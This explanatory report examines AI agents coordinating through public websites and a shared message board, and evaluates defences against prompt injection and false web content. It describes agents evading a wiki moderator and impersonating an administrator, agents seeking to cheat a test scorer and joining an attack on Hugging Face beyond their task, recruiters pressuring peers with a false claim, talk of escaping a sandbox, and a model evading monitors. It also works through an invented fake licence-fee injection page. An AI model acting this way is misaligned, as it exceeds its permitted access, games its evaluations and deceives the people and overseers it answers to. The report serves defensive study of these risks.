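On 4 September 2026, four AI safety researchers (Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen) reported that agents had been using DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers, as a message board. The company that ran the agents has confirmed that they wrote the text. According to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*, the wiki was 25 years old and had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade.

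Reuters counted more than 15,000 edits, while the researchers reported roughly 18,000 posts. noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to* describes the 18,000 as spread over a handful of wikis, which might explain part of the gap. It dates the activity to between 11 May and 22 June, which is hard to reconcile with the three months given by Townsend (2026) in *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website*.

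The researchers first attributed the edits to OpenAI's agents on indirect evidence. About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI often uses, and about half of the usernames seemed to refer to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Neither fact is conclusive, because anyone can rent an Azure server or choose such a username. But *OpenAI acknowledges agents' misuse of German wiki* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI said on 5 September that its agents had used wiki sites as impromptu message boards. OpenAI has the records and had every reason to deny a false story, so its statement settles the main question of authorship.

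wallstreet-online's *OpenAI-KI missbrauchte deutschsprachiges Wiki für Austausch*, a German news agency report, notes that OpenAI confirmed only that the activity came from its agents. The posts carried more than 3,700 different names, but the number of agents may differ, since one agent could use several names and several agents could choose the same one.

No person seems to have asked for these posts. According to noze, the agents' task did not call for them to coordinate. The posts are therefore agent-authored in the strict sense, and thousands of them are on the public web.

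### Whether the wiki posts were meant for other agents

Some of the early edits may have had nothing to do with other agents. An agent might edit a wiki to test whether it can, or to save notes for itself. tbreak reports that the agents made their first successful edit on 24 May and began addressing one another in June, when activity rose sharply.

The later posts, by contrast, include requests for answers, which can't be notes to oneself. Agents also predicted which questions would come next. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, quotes the researchers' finding that agents used the wiki to communicate with each other, "primarily to help them succeed at their task". (Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, but he is only passing on the researchers' account.)

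Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* quotes an agent's post from 19 June, when a moderator was deleting pages. The agent warned that a cleanup seemed to be under way and added, "If this page vanishes, try", followed by the name of a backup page. This advice would only help a reader who came back. Agents called the group a "swarm" in three posts, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*.

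The task gave the agents a reason to write to each other. According to wallstreet-online, they had to research questions on the web over several rounds, with much less time from the second round onwards. Some received questions that others had already answered, and could save time by reading those answers.

Many of the posts were meant for other agents, and their main purpose was cooperation. The writer and the reader had the same goal of doing well in a test. This harmed OpenAI, whose test results became less meaningful, and the wiki's administrator, who could not delete posts as fast as the agents wrote them.

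Some agents also posted deceptively, using an account they had created with a name almost identical to an administrator's. It is unclear whom they meant to fool, but the person deleting their posts seems a likelier target than other agents, who had come for answers and had little reason to care who ran the site. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, called the whole episode a hacking attempt, but OpenAI disputed that description. Their disagreement is about what the agents did to the wiki and has little bearing on whether the agents manipulated each other.

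Agents read the posts and pooled their answers, so the posts worked as communication. It is unclear whether reading them improved an agent's score, because the published accounts include no comparison between agents that read the wiki and similar agents that did not. Shared answers can also be wrong, and an agent that copied a wrong answer would repeat the mistake.

The wiki was probably not the only site involved. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers finding new sites within hours of the first report. Reuters lists a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher set up in 2008, the personal websites of two Polish tech workers and a hobbyists' site about text-editing software. Kobie's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* (2026) says Reuters found ten further sites and activity closer to spam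 than to hacking. The evidence for these sites is weaker than for DseWiki, as OpenAI has not publicly explained how or why its agents used other people's sites this way.

According to an incident report from the UK's AI Security Institute, cited by the law firm Steptoe, agents in separate runs of the institute's security tests used a public GitHub repository as a message board. The agents, mostly Anthropic's Mythos 5, left instructions and files there that later agents used.

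### What the agents in the Hugging Face incident wrote to each other

The most detailed record of agents writing to each other comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the agents' messages for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They could trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it and often see how its readers reacted.

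The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a program using one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way, so many agents had an impossible task. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone.

Agents first influenced one another by accident. Before any agent had posted a message, some noticed traces of other agents' routine work on a shared system, and one reasoned that these traces were important. On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One newcomer's reasoning began, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

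Nearly all of the messages began with "zz", which put them at the top of the list that agents usually read. Wijk and colleagues think the founder may have got the idea from an unrelated item whose name happened to begin with those letters.

Using automatic text patterns, Wijk and colleagues sorted most of the traffic between 7 and 13 July by content:

| Content | Number |
|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 |
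| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination | 3,810 |
| Automated logs | 3,115 |

They also found 24,778 messages directed at a particular agent, more than a third of all the sorted messages excluding files, so the agents were clearly writing for each other.

Most of this was cooperation. The founder sent its full notes to a later agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. Agents warned newcomers away from information that they thought would spoil their chances. A few traded favours. Agents also developed rules for sharing equipment, such as announcing a plan and waiting for objections. One agent, however, allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal.

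### Pressure, mistakes and imitation on the message board

Agents also used persuasion on the board. The agent that had taken over the founder's work became the chief organiser and handed out hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues randomly sampled 30 agents and found that nine had received work that traced back to this organiser.

Some of these assignments were to recruit other agents. The group wanted to run experiments that would probably make the agent running them fail its own test, so recruiters looked for agents with little of their budget left. One recruiter told its target that it would lose no points and that the experiment would save "hundreds", and asked it to "please honor commit". The message combined a claim that the target had nothing to lose, an appeal to the good of the group, and a reminder of an earlier promise. Korgul and colleagues found appeals to consistency to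 be among the most effective with web agents.

Some agents volunteered, and several crashed or ended their own runs in the process. Nobody had told the recruiters to use these arguments, so this is a documented case of agents choosing on their own to pressure other agents.

The claim that the target would lose no points was also wrong. Within hours of the board's creation, the agents had found a way to work out any task's flag without solving the task. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how each agent got its flag. They called any agent that had already seen its flag "poisoned" and assumed that it could no longer pass. Wijk and colleagues believe that OpenAI ran no such check. If so, a poisoned agent could have submitted its flag and received full marks, which it stood to lose by volunteering.

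The recruiter had probably made an honest mistake, because the whole group shared it. The founder had passed the same belief to its successor, and hundreds of agents then spent days trying to get around a check that did not exist. Although there was no attacker, these messages misled their readers as badly as a content attack would have.

Agents also influenced each other by example. On 10 July, one agent set up a folder as a personal inbox because the main list had become too long. About eight hours later another agent did the same, and within minutes a third looked at that inbox and created its own, which eventually held 124 items. None of these agents had argued for inboxes in general. The scripted teammates in the Check Point experiment had a similar effect by reporting what they had done.

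The agents also worried about impersonation, though the clearest case was an accident. On 13 July, an agent admitted that it had mistakenly posted under another's name and triggered an action that neither had wanted. Another noted in its reasoning that anyone could post under any name. Some agents then began adding cryptographic signatures, which prove that two messages come from the same author, and by the end of the day at least 19 agents had signed 429 messages. At least one reader seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature, in which case a forged signature would also have worked.

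### The effect of the messages on the attack

About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The timing suggests that the messages had a large effect. Early on 11 July, about 20% of the agents on the board were involved. Then one agent announced that it had found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and another confirmed it. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in.

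In their reasoning, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's search for a way to cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. The messages gave them a method, a reason and a large group that was already taking part, but did not trick them about what they were doing.

It is hard to tell how much each of these contributed. The announcement made an attack possible for agents that could not have found the method themselves, so participation might have risen even if the wording had no persuasive effect. Wijk and colleagues studied only agents that used the board and had no comparison group that received the method without the company of other agents.

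Wijk and colleagues raise the possibility that the agents may also have treated the messages as instructions. They mention a researcher's remark that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. An agent with such training has a good reason to do what another agent asks. The board would then be an instance of the problem that causes indirect prompt injection. But an agent might react differently to an order to attack a company if the order came from a stranger's web page rather than from another agent working on the same task.

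The investigators' findings depend heavily on AI analysis. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The investigators warn that they may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the group was. About 5% of the agents in the incident also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the agents doing the reading could have covered for others running on the same model, although the investigators noticed no case of this.

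OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report before publication. Wijk and colleagues state that this removed nothing important to their conclusions, except in the places they marked. The message counts and quoted messages come fairly directly from the data, so they are more reliable than the summaries of why agents did things.

### What single cases can establish

Agents can put pressure on other agents without anyone asking them to, as the recruiters did in the Hugging Face incident. They can also write to each other on public websites for weeks, as they did on the German wiki. One well-documented case of each is enough to prove that it can happen, whether or not the case is typical.

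Estimating how often agents write for other agents requires knowing how many had the opportunity. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July test, and about 1,200 of them, at most 6%, reached the board. Most of the others never found it, so the 6% doesn't measure how many agents would join such a group if they had the chance. On the public web, nobody knows how many agents had an opportunity to write for others and didn't.

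The known cases also came to light because they were conspicuous. The wiki went from two edits a year to thousands in a month. Hackerbot-claw put its own name and a lobster emoji on nearly everything it did. A single page that steers shopping agents towards a noisy coffee grinder would attract no such attention, and if it worked, neither the agents nor their users would notice anything to report. Known incidents are therefore likely to overrepresent clumsy attempts relative to successful ones.

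The cases are also not independent of each other. The wiki and the Hugging Face board both involved OpenAI's models, within a few weeks of each other, on tests where sharing answers could help. Researchers quoted by Fortune (2026) believe that different groups of agents were responsible, but models from one company may share training that leads them to seek each other out. According to researchers who spoke to Wijk and colleagues, the models in the July incident had been improvising message boards since at least May. The UK tests with Anthropic's models suggest that the behavior is not limited to OpenAI's models, but those agents were also taking security tests. By contrast, an agent that shops or answers email for one person has no obvious group of peers working on the same problem.

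In the attack on Datadog, the target is certain, but it is unclear who the author was, and the attempt failed. On the wiki and the Hugging Face board, agents certainly wrote for other agents and influenced them, but mostly to help. Showing that an agent decided by itself to mislead a stranger's agent, and succeeded, would require records from both agents. The writing agent's records would need to show that no person gave the order, and the reading agent's records would need to show that it would have acted differently without the text.

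## Tests of defences

A developer can defend an agent against a page without knowing who wrote it, but the author matters when testing the defence, because an AI can try far more drafts than a person can.

An invented example shows how the defences differ. A programmer tells a coding agent to install a free charting library and draw a sales graph with it. The agent searches for instructions and opens a page that looks like the library's documentation. Between two genuine installation steps, the page lists a fake £40 licence fee for commercial use, with a payment link. The agent can run commands, read the company's files and pay with a stored card. Zscaler found two sites that sought payment from AI agents, which suggests the example is plausible.

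The page has two versions. The plain version contains only the false fee, and the blunt version adds hidden instructions for AI agents to pay immediately.

### Training models to ignore planted instructions

Developers can train a model on large numbers of planted instructions and reward it for finishing the user's task without following them. OpenAI uses GPT-Red to generate attacks automatically. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of queries in internal tests of indirect prompt injection, up from 96.23% for an earlier model. The attack success rate therefore fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

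As with GPT-5.6, training against the same kind of attacker probably makes the result look better than it should. OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks (attempts by users to talk a model out of its safety rules) were stricter, because half of the prompts in the fixed set came from an attacker that had produced none of the training data.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models. Schneier (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that a single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The rates for the older Opus 4.8 were 0.5% and 5.5%. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6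 Sol.

Anthropic also tests its models as browser agents. For Opus 4.8, professional attackers targeted the model in 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of training, and VentureBeat reports that their success rate was 31% before safeguards engaged. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of zero for Opus 5 across 129 scenarios. That result is for Anthropic's own software, so it may include safeguards that the 31% excludes. If the scenarios were independent, the result would also be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%.

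A well-trained model should ignore the hidden order on the blunt licence page. But it can't ignore every instruction it finds, because the programmer wants it to follow the instructions in documentation. On the plain page, paying the fee looks like one more installation step, so an author who knows about the training would write the page that way.

### Why a hundred attempts succeed more often than one

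If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Real attempts are not independent, and the formula can overestimate their success. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on Opus 4.5, an older model, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Starting from the 4.7% rate, the formula would give about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred.

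| Attempts | Measured | Predicted if attempts are independent | Predicted if 37% of cases are unbreakable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

The last column assumes that no attempt ever works in 37% of cases, and that each attempt has a 7.5% chance of working in the other 63%. The prediction for *n* attempts is then 0.63 × (1 − 0.925^*n*). The 37% and 7.5% were chosen to fit the first and last rows, so only the middle row tests the prediction, and other mixtures of easy and hard cases would fit too. Still, it seems likely that there is some such mixture, in which repeated attempts eventually succeed in most of the easy cases but add little in the hard ones.

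The 4.7% figure roughly applies to a person who posts one draft. An author who tests drafts on a copy of the agent gets results closer to those in the bottom row, and also learns which cases are worth more effort.

VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic tested in two settings. When the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, an attacker succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the two-hundredth. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. A model's attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also states what the agent was doing.

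Astra's 0.21% is an average over queries, so it doesn't show how often repeated attempts would succeed. If every query had that chance independently, at least one of 100 queries would succeed about 19% of the time. If all of the successes came from 1% of the scenarios, even unlimited attempts would succeed in only that 1% of scenarios. For its adaptive jailbreak tests, OpenAI uses a stricter measure, which counts the model as successful only if it withstands all *n* attempts.

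### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A defence that does very well against a fixed list of attacks can still fail against an attacker who studies it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of them, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. The researchers tuned their attacks to each defence and broke most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

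Public competitions also test defences against attackers who adapt, since participants see what fails and try something else. A contest that Gray Swan (2025) ran with the UK's AI Security Institute drew 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, of which 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about Gray Swan's contests, Zou reports both a 100% attack success rate and one violation in every 25 chats. These figures are compatible if participants eventually broke every agent but most of their attempts failed. Zou also reports that 15% to 50% of attacks also worked on other models.

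A later contest covered only indirect prompt injection. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models and succeeded at least once against every model. Each model faced about 21,000 attacks on average, so even if only 1 in 30,000 attacks worked against a model, it would have had a roughly even chance of being compromised. The result rules out near-perfect security, but it doesn't distinguish models that resist most attacks from those that resist few.

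NIST, the US standards agency, considers such competitions a unique way to assess how well AI systems withstand adversarial pressure, and its AI centre took part in this one. The contest was not wholly independent of the developers, since the paper on it by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

The newest contest listed in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* ran from 16 to 27 November 2026. Attack success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan counts every message to a model as an attempt, so one long conversation can include many attempts. The contest doesn't appear to have been limited to prompt injection.

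iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports how often prompt injection alone succeeded within 15 attacks, as measured by Gray Swan. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best at 2.3%, with Anthropic's models close behind, and Nemotron did worst at 94.3%. Opus 5's rate in July was lower than Argon's, at 2.0%, so the two sets of results probably come from different versions of the benchmark; Gray Swan's changelog mentions a version 2.0.

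| Test | Attempts | Did the attacker adapt to this model? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal test of GPT-6 Astra | Rate per query | Probably, since GPT-Red can revise its drafts | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan's benchmark on Claude Opus 5, quoted by Schneier | 1 | Probably not | 0.2% |
| The same benchmark on Claude Opus 5 | 15 | Probably not | 2.0% |
| The same benchmark on GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | Probably not | 20.0% |
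| Gray Swan's later results for Gemini 4 Argon, reported by iAfrica | 15 | Probably not | 2.3% |
| Gray Swan's contest of November 2026 | Rate per message | Yes | 0.3% to 11.4% |

Some entries are marked "probably not" because Gray Swan takes its test attacks from its public competitions. People adapted those attacks to the models in the contests, which may not include the model under test. An AI author that revised its drafts against Opus 5 itself might succeed more than 2.0% of the time. Attackers are also improving. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, told reporters that they now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions. This fits Ye and colleagues' findings on role confusion.

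### Classifiers that screen pages

A classifier is a separate program, often a small language model, that reads a page before the agent does and blocks or flags it if the text looks like an attack. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft combines its classifier, Prompt Shields, with spotlighting, a technique that marks outside text so the model can distinguish it from the user's request.

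Anthropic's results with and without its safeguards give some idea of what screening adds, although the safeguards may include more than a classifier. With Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, an adaptive attacker succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts without safeguards and 2.09% with them, according to VentureBeat. The safeguards therefore stopped about 70% of the attacks that would have worked. With Opus 4.6 operating a screen, they lowered the success rate over 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, a reduction of 27%. The models and settings differ, but a smaller reduction over 200 attempts makes sense, because the attacker needs only one draft that gets past both the safeguards and the model.

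In the coding tests, none of 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 succeeded, while 7.03% of single attempts against the newer Opus 4.8 did. Opus 4.8 may be no weaker, because its test was probably harder: VentureBeat describes the attacker used against it as an adaptive tool from Gray Swan.

Screening makes an agent less useful when it blocks harmless pages, and injections are so rare that even a small error rate matters. Khodayari and colleagues found known injection phrases on about one page in 124,000. Suppose a classifier catches all of these but wrongly flags 0.1% of clean pages. For each real injection, it will flag about 124 harmless pages, so more than 99% of its alarms will be false. The developer can loosen the classifier and miss more attacks, or accept that the agent will lose access to pages it needs. Security tutorials that quote injections would probably be blocked most often.

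A classifier would probably flag the blunt licence page. The plain page is much harder to flag because thousands of real software companies publish pages with a price and a payment link. An author who could query the classifier, or a similar one, would also learn which wording avoids detection.

Developers can monitor the agent's behaviour as well as the page. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use outside the company for misaligned actions, at what it calls a "significant compute cost". This monitoring could catch an agent that suddenly pays a stranger. However, OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to. A planted instruction could perhaps also tell the agent to evade monitoring, though this would work only if the model followed it.

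### An attack outside the benchmark

In August 2026, a benchmark recorded no successful attacks on Claude Code in 720 attempts, while outside researchers reported that their own attack worked 60% to 80% of the time.

Both results can be right. If the 720 attempts were independent, a true success rate above about 0.4% is unlikely, but only for the kinds of attack in the benchmark. The researchers used a kind that the benchmark did not include. More attempts of the old kinds would have lowered the 0.4% limit without revealing this weakness.

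Willison (2026) first classified the case as prompt injection, but added a correction on 30 August after a reader pointed out that Claude never followed a malicious instruction from the website. Willison then called it "more of a confused environment attack", meaning that the agent's surroundings led to the harm. Training a model to refuse planted instructions does little against this kind of attack, which contains none, and benchmarks that rely on planted instructions won't measure how well a model resists it.

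The main reason to be careful with attack success rates close to zero is that they only measure how a model handles attacks somebody had already thought of. An AI author searching for weaknesses has no reason to limit itself to those, although finding a new kind of attack is harder than rewording an old one.

### Designs that limit what a page can cause

Some developers assume that a model will occasionally obey a planted instruction and limit the damage in advance. Debenedetti and colleagues proposed a design called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It works as follows:

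1. A planning model reads the user's request, but no web pages, and writes a short program of tool calls.
2. Another model, which has no tools, reads the pages and extracts values such as a version number.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each value came from. Before each tool call, it applies fixed rules, such as a ban on paying anyone whose details came from a web page.

A page can change a value but can't add a step to the program. This holds however many times an attacker tries, so the attempts calculation above doesn't apply to attacks that depend on adding a step. Microsoft's FIDES is a related system. According to PYMNTS, it uses information-flow control, or tracking data through a program, to block injections by fixed rules.

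CaMeL makes agents less flexible. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks such as managing email and making bank transfers, the same kind of agent completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. The loss could be larger for web browsing, because an agent often can't know which button to press until it has seen the page, and a plan that allows for every possibility gives very little protection.

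With CaMeL, the request to install a free library and draw a graph produces a plan with no payment step, so the agent doesn't pay the £40 under either version of the licence page. If the programmer had added "and buy any licence it needs", the plan would contain a payment that depends on whether a licence is necessary, and the false fee would trigger it. The rule about recipients might still stop the payment. An author who can guess common requests would target steps that the plan already contains and only need to supply a false value.

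Meta's "Rule of Two", also from 2025, is simpler. It lists three things an agent might do in one session: process untrusted input, have access to private data or sensitive systems, and change something or communicate with the outside world. An agent may do any two without supervision. If it needs all three, a person should approve its actions or otherwise supervise it. The Rule of Two is a design rule, so it has no attack success rate of its own.

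The coding agent in the example breaks the rule because it reads strangers' pages, holds the company's card and files, and can send payments. Removing the card would stop it from making payments on its own, but it could still follow planted instructions to send files out. For the agent to comply without supervision, the developer would have to block all its outside actions, limit it to trusted pages, or keep it away from anything sensitive, any of which would make it a worse coding agent.

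### Asking the user

Many agents ask the user to confirm before making a purchase or taking another irreversible step. In the licence page example, the agent would ask the programmer to approve £40 for a charting licence. This prevents the payment if the programmer knows that the library is free or is suspicious enough to check. Otherwise the programmer has only the page's false claim to go on, possibly restated by the agent in words that sound more trustworthy.

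Asking the user to confirm an action relies on the agent to report that action honestly, and an attack can target the report too. In the contest that Dziemian describes, participants had to hijack the agent and keep the user from noticing. All 13 models failed at least once. A confirmation box is therefore safer if ordinary software fills in the amount and recipient directly from the payment request, with no wording from the model.

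Asking for approval also takes up the user's time, and probably their attention. If, for illustration, an agent asks 20 times a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful, the user will see a harmful request about every 50 days, after approving roughly 1,000 good ones. People who have approved that many in a row are unlikely to read the next one closely. An author can exploit this by requesting a small sum for something that looks routine, such as £40 for a licence.

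### False answers from agents that take no harmful action

Suppose all of these defences work and the agent can't pay. It installs the library, draws the graph and leaves the programmer a note that commercial use costs £40, with the link, and the programmer then pays manually.

Under the tests above, this would mostly count as a success for the defence, because the agent obeyed no planted instruction and took no forbidden action. CaMeL doesn't prevent it either, because the model that reads the page returns "licence fee: £40" as a value, and a plan that includes a report to the user will copy that value into the report. Schlichtkrull cites the CaMeL paper to support the claim that attacks with "no consequences on the data flow" are outside the scope of traditional prompt injection defences.

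For many users, false sources that mislead an agent's answers are a bigger risk than the hidden instructions that developers have been defending against. Most research and shopping questions require only an answer from the agent, and the harm comes when a person acts on it. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, hidden instructions almost never swayed an answer, but chains of false sources often did. A developer who tested only hidden instructions would have judged the agents almost perfectly safe.

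No developer has published figures on false content comparable to the Gray Swan rates. This may be partly because the right behaviour is harder to define. An agent should never follow a web page's instruction to email a company's files to a stranger, but it should usually believe what it reads on web pages.

### Checking claims and judging who published them

Schlichtkrull proposes that agents use methods from automated fact-checking. An agent would choose the claims worth checking, look for outside evidence, investigate who made each claim, decide what to believe, and explain the decision to the user. Choosing claims comes first because checking everything would be slow and expensive. In the licence example, the fee is worth checking because money depends on it, but the default chart colour is not.

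He also ran his 60 scenarios with two kinds of help for the models: a sentence refuting the text and a critical note about its source.

| Help given to the model | Misleading texts passed on, average of 19 models | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6% | 61.7% | 98.3% |
| Refutation | 39.0% | 3.3% | 76.7% |
| Note about the source | 15.0% | 0% | 50.0% |
| Both | 4.7% | 0% | 31.7% |

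Warning the models about the source helped more than telling them the claim was false. Larger models did not reliably use this help better. Llama 3.1 8B, among the smallest of the 19, had the lowest rate when given a refutation, and Claude Sonnet 4 did better than the larger Claude Opus 4. Schlichtkrull suggests that judging sources may be a separate ability from reasoning, in which case more capable models won't automatically be safer from false content.

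These figures are a best case because Schlichtkrull wrote the refutations and source notes himself, so the models didn't have to find them. According to his paper, the best fact-checking systems correctly verify 60% to 65% of real claims. If such a system found a useful refutation in 60% of cases and nothing in the rest, the average rate with refutations alone would be about 0.6 × 39.0% + 0.4 × 88.6% = 59%. Wrong verdicts that endorsed a lie would raise it further.

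All the test texts were also misleading, so a model that rejected everything with a warning attached would have scored perfectly. A real agent has to handle false warnings about honest sites. For example, a dishonest shop could exploit the defence by publishing a "refutation" of its rival's noise measurements. Caution has drawbacks even without an attacker, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed with OpenClaw.

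A check would probably work against the licence page. The agent could look in the library's official code repository, find a free licence and ignore the fee. The author's best response is to make a claim that public sources can't confirm or refute, such as new commercial terms that supposedly began this morning. Schlichtkrull makes a similar point about appeals after a disaster, when people want to donate before good evidence is available. The author could also plant supporting evidence where the checker will look. An AI author could do this with little effort and test the evidence on a copy of the checker.

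Schlichtkrull describes a defence by Xiang and colleagues (2024) for agents that retrieve a fixed number of passages, some of them planted. As long as at least one passage is honest, the method guarantees that the attacker can't hide the information in it from the agent. But the guarantee doesn't cover the agent's answer, which may still be based on the planted passages.

The same claims often recur, which helps defenders. Schlichtkrull suggests having agents consult databases of existing fact-checks, since they can easily look up a lie that someone has already refuted. This would work less well against an author who writes a new claim for each target.

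### Signed identity for agents and publishers

A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a particular key. With Web Bot Auth, the standard that ChatGPT's agent uses, agents sign their requests to websites, so a website can admit known agents and block impostors. This protects the website more than the agent. It also makes cloaking easier, because a site that can identify agents can show them different content from what people see.

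Signatures from publishers would help agents more. If the charting library's developers signed their documentation, and the agent already knew their key, it could tell that the page with the fee came from somebody else. Knowing the right key is difficult, because someone writing a fake page can also register a plausible domain, create a key and sign the page correctly. That signature would prove only that the domain's owner wrote the page. The agent needs a reason to connect the library with its developers' key, such as a link from a package registry it already trusts.

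An agent could refuse all unsigned pages, but it would then lose access to most small sites and forums, including many honest ones that would help it catch a false fee. Agents also have to verify the signatures they receive, which at least one agent in the Hugging Face incident seems not to have done.

Even a verified publisher can be wrong or dishonest. A grinder shop with a valid signature can still understate the noise of its grinder. And if the library's real documentation site allows comments, an author can post the false fee there, and an agent that trusts the whole site will treat it as the publisher's own statement.
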